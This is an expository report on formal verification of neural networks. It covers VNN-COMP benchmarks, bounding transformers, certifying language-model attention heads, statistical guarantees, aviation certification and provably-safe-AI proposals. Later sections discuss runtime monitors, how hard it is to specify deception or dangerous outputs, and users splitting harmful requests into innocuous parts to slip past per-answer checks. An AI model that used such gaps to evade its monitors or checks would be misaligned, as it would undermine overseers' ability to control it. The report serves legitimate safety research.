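Some old tools will be hard to run again. Several need commercial licences for MATLAB or Gurobi, and old GPU software may not run on new chips. The file format could also become an obstacle. Ladner and colleagues say the plan is to move the contest fully to VNN-LIB 2.0 next year, but tools from before 2026 can read only the first version. Unless someone keeps the old property files or converts the new ones where possible, older verifiers won't run on the new benchmarks.

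### Benchmarks for tracking progress

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues listed scored benchmarks "specifically designed for year-on-year progress tracking" among their ideas for future contests. Ladner and colleagues repeated the idea in the same words in 2026, but the contest still has no such benchmark.

If a competition uses the same problems every year, its results are comparable across years, but teams can tune their tools to those problems over time. Changing the problems makes tuning matter less, but a higher score may then mean only that the new problems are easier.

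A tracking benchmark could keep half of its instances fixed and draw the other half afresh each year by the same procedure. The organisers would also run the same versions of a few tools on both halves every year. If one of these tools solved 60 new instances one year and 70 the next, readers would know that the second draw was easier. SuperSimple could be one of the tools because it is small and open and needs no licence. But it proves nothing on the hardest image benchmarks, so the organisers would also need a stronger tool, such as the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN.

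Fixed instances also make small improvements easier to detect. Suppose a new version of a verifier solves ten more instances than the old one, out of 200. If the two versions were run on different random draws, and each solved about 70%, a difference of ten would be only slightly more than one standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. If both were run on the same 200 instances, and the new version solved 12 that the old one missed but failed on two that the old one solved, the evidence of improvement would be much stronger. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 80 comparisons.

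The problems would have to be hard enough to leave room for several years of improvement. ACAS Xu and VGGNet16 are no longer hard enough, because the best tool solves every instance. ViT is a better candidate, since α,β-CROWN still leaves more than a third of the ViT instances unsolved, but the organisers would first have to find out whether ACT's answers are correct.

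## From benchmark networks to language models

Other features of a verification problem affect its difficulty far more than the size of the network does. α,β-CROWN solves every instance on VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but often fails to verify vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 each. VGGNet-16 is larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, so the competition reached the size of some language models years ago. However, none of the 2026 benchmarks contains a language model.

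### Size and difficulty

The table lists seven of the 2026 benchmarks, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | One pixel to all 150,528 values | 20 min | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 95% |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 100% |
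| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62% |
| safeNLP | about 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 100% |

The lattice networks are much simpler than their size suggests. Each one takes the minimum of the linear functions in each of several groups, then outputs the largest of these minimums. The biggest ones in the contest use 64 linear functions of two inputs, with only 192 coefficients in total. Many verifiers accept only fully connected networks, so the proposer rewrote the lattices in that form, which filled the weight matrices with zeros. SobolBox answered all 32 instances correctly by sampling.

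The image generators draw a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The picture has thousands of pixel values, but they all depend on five numbers: the distance and four that control the surroundings. A verifier can split the ranges of those five numbers instead of neurons.

In VGGNet-16, changing a single pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million units in the first layer, because each unit receives only a three-by-three patch of pixels. The benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes to the whole image, so it is unclear how impressive the proofs for those changes are.

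The effect of the number of inputs and the size of the change is easiest to see in a single ReLU unit in the first layer. Let z₀ be its incoming value for the unchanged input, and let w_i be its weights on the inputs that vary. If each of these may change by up to ε, the unit is unstable when

|z₀| < ε × (sum of |w_i| over the inputs that vary).

Suppose the unit is connected to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the weights have an average size of 0.05, z₀ is 0.4 and ε is 1/255. Changing one pixel, which has three values, moves the incoming value by at most 0.0006, so the unit is stable. Changing all 3,072 values can move it by 0.6, so the unit is unstable. Halving ε would make the unit stable again. The condition does not include the network's number of parameters.

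Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Kaulen's runs for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark included four CIFAR-10 networks, two for each size of change. The table shows how many of the 10,000 images α,β-CROWN failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

| Permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 658 |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 1,433 |
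| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 134 |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 132 |

Making the network wider more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. The larger change also caused fewer timeouts, which seems to contradict the calculation above. But Kaulen trained each network for the size of change it would be tested on, and training for 8/255 sacrificed a lot of accuracy to make the networks easier to verify. A larger change also makes more images vulnerable to a quick attack, which leaves fewer difficult cases.

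These results are a better guide than the seven-benchmark table, which compares problems selected in different ways. For example, the 62% for the vision transformers would be higher if the proposers had not filtered out easy images. Even so, the contest's transformers are hard to verify for their size.

### What makes transformers hard to bound

A transformer treats its input as a list of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and square patches in an image model. It represents each token as a vector and uses an operation called attention to mix information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values:

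a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

s_ij = exp(a_ij) / (sum of exp(a_im) over all tokens m)

o_i = sum of s_ij v_j over all tokens j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The second step is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

The first difficulty is the product of query and key. Elsewhere in the network, a layer multiplies a varying quantity by a fixed weight, but in attention both factors vary. Suppose q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two factors as independent and give a range from 0.25 to 2.25. Linear relaxation accounts for both factors' dependence on t and narrows the range to 0.75–1.25.

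Errors from products also grow quickly as the ranges of the factors widen. If the two ranges have widths a and b, even the tightest linear bounds can miss the true product by a·b/4. Doubling both ranges quadruples this error, whereas doubling the range at an unstable ReLU unit only doubles the error there. Each attention head also computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long requires four times as many scores from a model with the same number of parameters.

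Softmax can turn moderately loose bounds on attention scores into almost useless bounds on attention weights. With two tokens, each weight depends only on the difference between the two scores. If that difference lies between −1 and 1, the first token's weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the bounds on the difference widen to −5 and 5, the weight can be anything from 0.007 to 0.993.

A verifier can recover some precision by using the fact that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5, so a verifier cannot prove that the first is larger. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

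Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, a value 0.5 above the mean could become anything from 0.5 to 5. The squares of the normalised values always add up to the number of values in the vector, so no normalised value can exceed the square root of that number in magnitude. In the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 values, this limit is about 27.7. It keeps the bounds finite, but typical normalised values are around 1, so the limit alone is far too loose to prove much.

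Each layer starts with the previous layer's loose bounds and adds more error. If every layer made the bounds 1.5 times wider, they would be 3.4 times too wide after three layers and about 130 times after 12, the number of layers in the smallest GPT-2.

The contest's transformers avoid much of this. One has two layers and divides each 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads per layer, and each head compares very few tokens. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses a mean and standard deviation that stay fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear layer. The networks classify about 60% of the unchanged test images correctly. Even with these simplifications, and leaving aside ACT's disputed answers, no tool proved more than 62% of the properties.

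Changing the network is also an option for language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 that uses sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax. Over 5,000 steps of extra training, its developers replaced all 25 layer normalisations, one after another, with fixed linear maps. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056, so it assigned the correct next token a probability about 0.9% lower on average. This suggests that layer normalisation need not be a permanent obstacle to verification. But a proof about the altered model does not cover the original, so developers would have to deploy the altered one.

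### What safeNLP leaves unproved

safeNLP is the contest's closest approach to language. Its proposers had two uses in mind. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask, and medical chatbots can give harmful advice. They therefore used one collection of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another of medical queries.

Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues developed the procedure behind the benchmark. They start with a sentence from the positive class, such as a way of asking "are you a robot?", and produce variants of it by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, another language model, turns each variant into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The procedure then draws the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The verifier must prove that a small classifier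 assigns every point in the box to the positive class.

The verifier checks only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. At most 128 neurons can therefore be unstable, compared with up to 300 in an ACAS Xu network. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could settle every instance.

Even α,β-CROWN's 418 proofs on this benchmark provide little evidence about how a chatbot will behave. They do not cover the step from sentence to vector, so a new phrasing of the question could produce a vector outside the box. They also do not cover the chatbot's response after the classifier has recognised the question, so the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

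The counterexamples are hard to interpret too. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the variants of one sentence come near very few of them. Most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence that anyone would write, so a counterexample at such a point may never occur in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this mismatch between real objects and the vectors that represent them the "embedding gap". It also points out that the inputs a network will encounter usually have no precise mathematical definition. For photographs, small regions around known examples are a reasonable substitute for that definition, but a small change to the vector for a piece of text may not correspond to any change in the words.

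The benchmark's proposers suggest a more modest use for such classifiers, as filters that screen inputs to a larger system. A proof about a filter can be useful even without one about the model behind it, provided the box contains the sentences that matter.

### Proofs about language models

Zhang and colleagues went further and analysed the inside of actual language models. They used BERT-tiny, a very small model that in this case judges whether film reviews are positive, and two versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters. They mainly asked whether the token that receives an attention head's largest weight stays the same under every small change to the input vectors.

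They represent sets of values with constrained polynomial zonotopes. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope allows products of its varying coefficients, so it can represent 1 − t² from the earlier example exactly. The constraints can express facts such as the weights adding up to 1. In BERT-tiny's first layer, this representation makes the attention scores exact. GPT-2 normalises each vector before computing its scores, which adds an error even in the first layer.

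One experiment used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer, numbered 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token detectors. When each value could change by up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved that head 0.10 kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for head 0.1 in only one. With changes of 0.002, the proof failed for both heads.

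Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The allowed set around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence. If users can only type text, running the model once on that sentence would show what it does on every input in the set that they could enter.

Sets that contain several real sentences are harder. Zhang and colleagues built such sets for BERT-tiny from groups of five paraphrases. Both attention heads in the first layer had passed the stability test almost every time with the small changes of up to 0.002. On the paraphrase sets, one head passed in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%, depending on the group.

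The argument for deeper layers is weaker. A polynomial zonotope gains terms so quickly that passing it through one layer after another becomes impractical after the first. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate the whole stack of layers with one linear function, computed at the original input, and add a margin for the error. They can calculate a margin that is guaranteed to be large enough, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and multiply it by 1.5 or 2.

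They describe all their results as sound. This is justified for the first layer, but a sampled estimate with a safety factor can be too small. Random sampling and attacks found no violation of a supposedly proved property in 450 tests, which is encouraging but is the same kind of evidence as any unsuccessful attack. The guaranteed margin would probably be much too wide to use. On a four-layer test network, it was at least 75 times as wide as the sampled estimate.

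On the 355-million-parameter model, the method certified 41% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 91%. Because the method is incomplete, the 50% of cases between those figures are an unknown mix of true properties it could not prove and violations the attacks missed. Each case took about 45 minutes. The published dimensions imply inputs of eight tokens, shorter than most sentences. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10^37 such inputs.

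Two teams from the contest have also turned to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, which encloses the output of each layer in a zonotope and adds an interval to cover the error from each curved function. The NeuralSAT team published *ZonoGPT* in September 2026. Its subtitle, *Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, suggests that the team is still looking for a suitable way to represent sets of values inside such models. The contest cannot yet measure progress on this problem.

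Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response. The proof would let a user detect that someone had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Unlike neural network verification, it covers one completed computation rather than every input in a set, and it would be just as valid for a harmful response.

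### Dividing a proof into parts

Compositional verification divides a large network into smaller pieces. Suppose that the first half of a network turns an input x into intermediate values h, and the second half turns h into the output. Someone chooses a set M of intermediate values, and the verifier proves two statements:

- For every allowed x, the first half produces an h in M.
- For every h in M, the second half produces an acceptable output.

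Proofs for the two halves of a network can together prove a property of the whole network. The NeuralSAT team has published a method of this type, which it calls assume-guarantee reasoning because the proof for the second half assumes what the first half guarantees.

The difficulty lies in choosing M. Take the earlier example,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

and let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of its two ReLU units. If M only requires h₁ to lie between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, the first statement is true. But M then includes h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which gives an output of 1, so the verifier cannot prove that f(x) never exceeds 0.6. Adding the requirement h₂ ≥ h₁ − 0.5 removes this impossible combination and brings the highest output down to 0.5.

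In a language model, M would have to describe thousands of values for every token. A box would probably lose too many of the relationships between those values, while a precise description could be as hard to find and check as the original proof. Compositional verification therefore works best where engineers already know what one part of a system should pass to the next. For example, they could verify that a camera network estimates distance to within a metre, and separately that the controller is safe with errors of up to a metre.

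### Proofs based on how a network works

Another way to shorten a proof is to understand the network first. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Gross and colleagues applied it to verification in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to return the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

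For such a small task, trying every input is a proof. Four numbers from 0 to 63 allow about 16.8 million combinations, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. If the attention head reliably gives most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output, we can prove the result by checking those two facts instead of every combination. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was the network behaviour that their explanations left out, because each small unexplained error needs its own worst-case allowance and these allowances add up.

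*Towards Verifiable Transformers* takes up the same idea by turning explanations of a model's internal circuits into limited claims that a solver can check. To make this checking possible, the paper replaces softmax and layer normalisation with simpler functions. The work also ran into the rounding problems seen in the contest. Merging the new linear maps into neighbouring layers should have left the model mathematically identical, but low-precision arithmetic made the merged and unmerged versions appear to differ substantially. At higher precision, their outputs differed by less than 0.0001.

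An explanation can support a proof only if it holds on every allowed input, but researchers usually find explanations by studying individual inputs. In the experiment with duplicate names, Zhang and colleagues could certify the claim for heads 0.1 and 0.10 together on only one of 60 sentences, even for changes of 0.0005. For heads 0.3 and 0.4, in the same layer, they certified it on all 60. A failed certificate does not prove that an explanation is wrong, but a longer proof cannot rely on an explanation that has not been certified.

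A certified explanation of an attention head does not by itself guarantee how the model will answer, because other parts of the model can change the output while the head keeps attending to the same token.

### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods apply to networks of any size, because they only need to run the network. Suppose that a tester draws n inputs at random from the allowed set, and none of them violates the property. If a share p of all inputs did violate it, the chance of this result would be

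(1 − p)^n.

If at least one input in 1,000 violates the property, the chance that 6,905 independent random samples all satisfy it is just under 0.1%. A tester who finds no violations in that many samples can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one input in 1,000 violates the property. The required number of samples is the same for a network with 4,000 parameters as for one with a trillion.

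NNV and n2v use conformal prediction, which relies on a similar argument. In the simplest version, the tool runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the highest output. If one more input comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to produce the highest output, so the chance that the new output exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 1 in 1,000. NNV's developers say that this approach scales better to large networks and inputs than their star sets do.

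The difference from a proof is clear when the two claims are written out:

**Proof:** N(x) lies in ψ for every x in φ.

A statistical guarantee means that, with confidence 1 − β, the probability that N(x) lies outside ψ is at most p when x comes from the distribution D.

The statistical claim allows some inputs to fail and applies only to inputs drawn from D. There is also a chance of up to β that the samples were misleading and the claim is false. A proof has none of these limitations if the verifier is sound and the deployed program behaves like the network the verifier analysed.

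The spike function g from the discussion of sampling illustrates the gap. It exceeds 0.6 on only 0.4% of its input range, so the statement "at least 99.5% of inputs satisfy g(x) ≤ 0.6" is true even though some inputs violate the bound. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but an attacker can search for the inputs that violate it. Scale also matters, because a system with a failure rate of one in a million would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

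For language models, the choice of distribution is often the weakest point. A tester might sample from last month's prompts, but users will write different ones next month, and some will look for prompts that make the model misbehave.

Randomised smoothing offers more protection against attackers, because its guarantee covers every input within a certain distance. It does this by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that the most common answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half. The new classifier's answer then stays the same for every change of length less than

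r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

The formula is proven, but p has to be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is then about 0.6, though there is up to a 0.1% chance that the estimate of p is too high and the guarantee is false. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still give a different answer after a tiny change, so the operator has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for each answer.

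The method is harder to apply to a language model than to an image classifier. Adding Gaussian noise to word vectors raises the problem of the embedding gap again, so versions for text usually delete or replace random words, and their guarantee covers a limited number of word changes. These versions work best when the model chooses among a few fixed answers, such as whether a message is harmful. When a model writes whole paragraphs, 1,000 noisy copies of a prompt may produce 1,000 different texts, with no most common answer to return.

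## What the record implies for small systems and for frontier models

The contest's record is strongest for small networks that read a limited set of sensor values and must meet requirements engineers can write as inequalities. Collins Aerospace's networks for predicting the remaining life of a mechanical part are one example. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 instances, and Ladner and colleagues report that each tool proved 45 properties and found 17 violated.

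### Proofs about a worn bearing

The three networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 numbers as input, mostly sensor measurements taken at successive moments. For the robustness properties, Collins lets only 2 to 16 of these numbers vary, by 5% to 40%. At most 4% of the inputs can therefore change at once, which helps explain why so many tools succeed. In the contest's CIFAR-10 problems, all 3,072 inputs can change.

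The 45 proofs are probably right. The seven tools use a mix of methods, including star sets and bound propagation, so a bug in one shared method is unlikely to explain their agreement. CORA, which uses zonotopes, also proved 45 properties, although it found none of the counterexamples.

But a network may still be unsafe after an instance is settled, since 27% of these properties fail. An engineer has to decide whether the readings in each counterexample could occur in service. If they could, the engineer can retrain the network, restrict its use or show that the requirement was too strict.

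A second Collins benchmark, in the extended track, has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, with a time limit that averaged an hour per property. Because all six properties were false, the benchmark provides no evidence that verifiers can prove anything about a network with that many inputs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins used the bearing estimator as the test case for a joint study in 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, all of which are among the agency's certification objectives. The estimator supports maintenance on the ground. The agency notes that the tools need further development before they scale.

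Regulators have a reason to want neural network verification. For ordinary software, engineers measure coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A proof about a whole set of inputs replaces some of the assurance that coverage gives for ordinary software.

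The set of inputs a proof covers still has to be the right one. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wanted requirements that hold everywhere in the estimator's operating range. To make the problem manageable, they proved local properties around the points of a test dataset and left evidence for this reduction to future work. If only 16 of 800 inputs vary around each test point, the sets covered have no volume in the 800-dimensional range, however many points there are. The argument that they represent the whole range therefore depends on the test data.

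Engineers are using verifiers on other small systems. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used Marabou to measure how far the inputs of a satellite's fault-detection networks can change before the outputs become unstable. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, checked that a network's estimate of braking distance moves in the right direction when an input changes.

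Verification can also reveal unintended behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou proved that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The second finding is arguably more useful than the proof, because the engineers could act on it.

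### What regulatory certification needs besides proofs

A network that predicted 1,000 hours of remaining life for every bearing would pass any robustness test, because its output never changes. It would also satisfy a monotonicity requirement that only forbids the output from moving in the wrong direction. Since a useless estimator can be proven to have both properties, a regulator also needs evidence that the predictions are accurate and that the data represent real bearings.

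EASA's objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, require developers to document where their data came from, test on independent datasets and give a quantified bound on how well the model generalises to new inputs. Developers must also show that converting the trained model into the program that runs on the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, they must work out which evidence to redo. A contest proof concerns the network file, so developers would still have to do most of this work.

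In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests also asking applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the operator will notice that incoming data have drifted from the training data. A mechanic who trusts the bearing estimator's number too much could cause an accident even if all 62 properties held.

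Regulators demand more rigour when the consequences of failure are worse. Aviation software is assigned a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first exclude machine-learning components at levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins on a way to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. In its initial white paper, Collins submitted test results as its verification evidence.

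Formal proofs would be most valuable at the levels where EASA does not yet accept networks, while at level D a developer may not need them. Cofer, who works at Collins, was more permissive in 2023. He argued that even level A could be achievable for networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, excluding images, if developers used formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. For the formal methods, he recommended α,β-CROWN, NNV and other leading tools from VNN-COMP, so the contest already influences which tools aviation engineers consider.

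The rules for machine learning in aviation are still being developed. EASA planned to use the Collins study in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in 2022. The project's three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection for maintenance. Its final report covers robustness, how representative the data are and how well models generalise. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it proposed a third version of its technical guidance. In a 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov describes the industry standard for machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, as still under development.

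For small networks, the main obstacles to regulatory certification now lie outside the verifier. The tools can solve the bearing problems in minutes, but it takes much longer to decide which problems to give them and to show that the answers apply to an aircraft in service.

### Why contest results cannot be projected to frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Take one trillion parameters as a round figure for such a model. The larger of the contest's two vision transformers has about 76,000, so the distance between them is

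log₂(1,000,000,000,000 / 76,000) ≈ 23.6 doublings.

If the network size that verifiers can handle doubled every year, it would reach a trillion parameters around 2050, or around 2038 if it doubled every six months. The benchmark has used the same two networks since 2023 and nobody tried larger ones, so the results don't show whether verifiers can now handle larger networks or which date is more likely.

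The contest's largest network seems to offer a growth rate, but it fails a simple test. Between 2020 and 2022 the record rose from 855,600 to 138 million parameters, which is 7.3 doublings in two years, or about 3.7 a year. Another 12.8 doublings would have led to a trillion:

12.8 / 3.7 ≈ 3.5 years.

A forecaster in mid-2022 would therefore have expected trillion-parameter networks in the contest by about the start of 2026. The largest network in the 2026 report still has 138 million parameters, so that forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 7,000.

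The early growth in network size came from proposers' choices. Stanley Bak added the image classifier to push the tools towards larger networks, and the well-known design he chose happened to have 138 million parameters. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, as the comparison with the much smaller transformers showed. A better projection would come from fixing the type of network and the property, then measuring how proof time grows with size. The contest has not run that experiment on transformers.

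Even a reliable growth rate for verifiable network size would only predict when a verifier could show that a huge image classifier gives the same answer when pixel values change by 1/255. It would not predict when a verifier could rule out deception or help with weapons, which is what people who worry about frontier models want.

### Writing the property down

The engineers who designed ACAS Xu could write their requirements as formulas because the inputs and outputs had physical meanings. One property, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes it, concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict". The situation translates into ranges for five measurements. Since the lowest of the five scores determines the advice, the requirement becomes:

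y_clear > the lowest of the other four scores, for every input in those ranges.

Two engineers might disagree about what counts as "directly ahead", but they could settle the matter by choosing an angle.

For a language model N, the corresponding requirement might be:

Dangerous(x, N(x)) = false, for every prompt x up to a given length.

The set of prompts is enormous but easy to define. "Dangerous" is harder to define, and no one can start on a proof without an exact definition of it.

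The simplest way to define dangerous answers is to list forbidden words or passages. But a model could avoid all of them and still give the same instructions in other words. Another approach is to train a second network to classify answers as dangerous or safe, and to require that it never flag the model's answers. This requirement can be written as an exact formula relating the two networks, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows. However, if the classifier misses some dangerous answers, a model proven to meet the requirement could still produce them.

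The danger also depends on facts outside the text. The same explanation of a chemical reaction may be harmless to a student and useful to a poisoner. A user can split a dangerous request into ten questions that each look innocent, and all ten answers would satisfy a property that covers only single answers. The specification also has to require useful answers to legitimate questions, because otherwise a model that returned an empty answer to every prompt would satisfy it, and this requirement is no easier to formalise.

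Deception is harder still, because it concerns the relation between what a model states and what it treats as true. A formula would need a function that determines what the model treats as true from the values inside the network. The VNN-LIB 2.0 file format can now refer to those values, but there is no agreed function. Researchers can train a small classifier to separate true from false statements using a model's internal values, but success on a test set does not establish that the classifier works on every prompt, which a proof would require.

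Some narrower properties are easy to state. For example, a developer could require that the model's most likely first word begin a refusal after each of 1,000 listed prompts. The developer could check this without a verifier by running the model 1,000 times. The property becomes hard to check only when it must also cover every rephrasing of those prompts, which also makes it hard to state.

### Guarantees about the surrounding system

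The best-known proposals for provably safe AI try to avoid proving things about a huge network directly. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. They argue mainly that finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but a short and trustworthy program can check it. Because even a superhuman system can't prove a false theorem, people could use proofs from an AI system they did not trust.

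In some cases, they expect the guarantee to apply to ordinary code rather than to the network itself. AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware could then block programs that lack the required proofs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, sets out a more general framework. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't have to rule out every failure.

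The appeal of moving the guarantee outside the network is clear from a small example. Suppose that an AI agent requests a payment of y pounds, and ordinary software pays only

g(y) = the smaller of y and 100.

Then g(y) never exceeds 100, whatever the agent requests. The proof takes one line and is the same whether the agent has a thousand parameters or a trillion. This limits the agent's total spending only if the agent has no other way to make payments and the number of requests is also limited, since 1,000 requests of £100 each would all pass. Both conditions depend on the software and the bank, which engineers have more experience checking than neural networks.

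Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration that tested a similar arrangement in aviation. A neural network and a backup planner each proposed a route, and a separate monitor predicted where both routes would lead and selected one. The engineers also ran the system with a deliberately defective network. A guarantee for such a system can rest mainly on the monitor and the backup, so it can hold even if the network is too large to verify.

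But the monitor has to predict the consequences of an action, and critics focus on this requirement. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people care about arise in the physical world. Guaranteeing that a new molecule will not harm anyone, for instance, would require a far more precise model of human biology than any that exists, and detailed data about the people exposed to it. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

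Dalrymple and colleagues' framework concedes part of this objection, because its guarantees hold only relative to the world model. The cost of the concession can be made exact. Suppose that the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, and that the model's probability for any outcome, or group of outcomes, is wrong by at most δ. Then

actual probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

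If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the guaranteed limit is slightly above one in a hundred, and nearly all of it comes from δ. A stronger verifier could reduce ε to zero and barely change the limit. The main work would be to reduce δ and justify its estimate, and both require real-world measurements.

The yearly ARCH-COMP contest has a neural-network category that complements VNN-COMP and shows what such guarantees look like where a world model exists. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 problems in which a small neural network controls a physical system described by equations. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The tools have to show that if the car in front, travelling at about 32 metres per second, suddenly slows down, the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds.

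The cars start at least 79 metres apart, and the required distance is at first about 52 metres. The equations include air drag and the delay before a car responds to its controls. But the front car brakes at only about 2 metres per second squared, while an emergency stop on a dry road can reach 8. A proof would hold for this gentler braking but would not cover an emergency stop. Engineers can fix this by changing the braking rate and running the tools again. They can't do the same for a chatbot's effect on its users, because no equations describe that effect.

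Dickson's objection is strong against promises to prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, but much weaker against guarantees for a payment system, a power grid or a vehicle, where engineers already rely on approximate models and allow margins for error.

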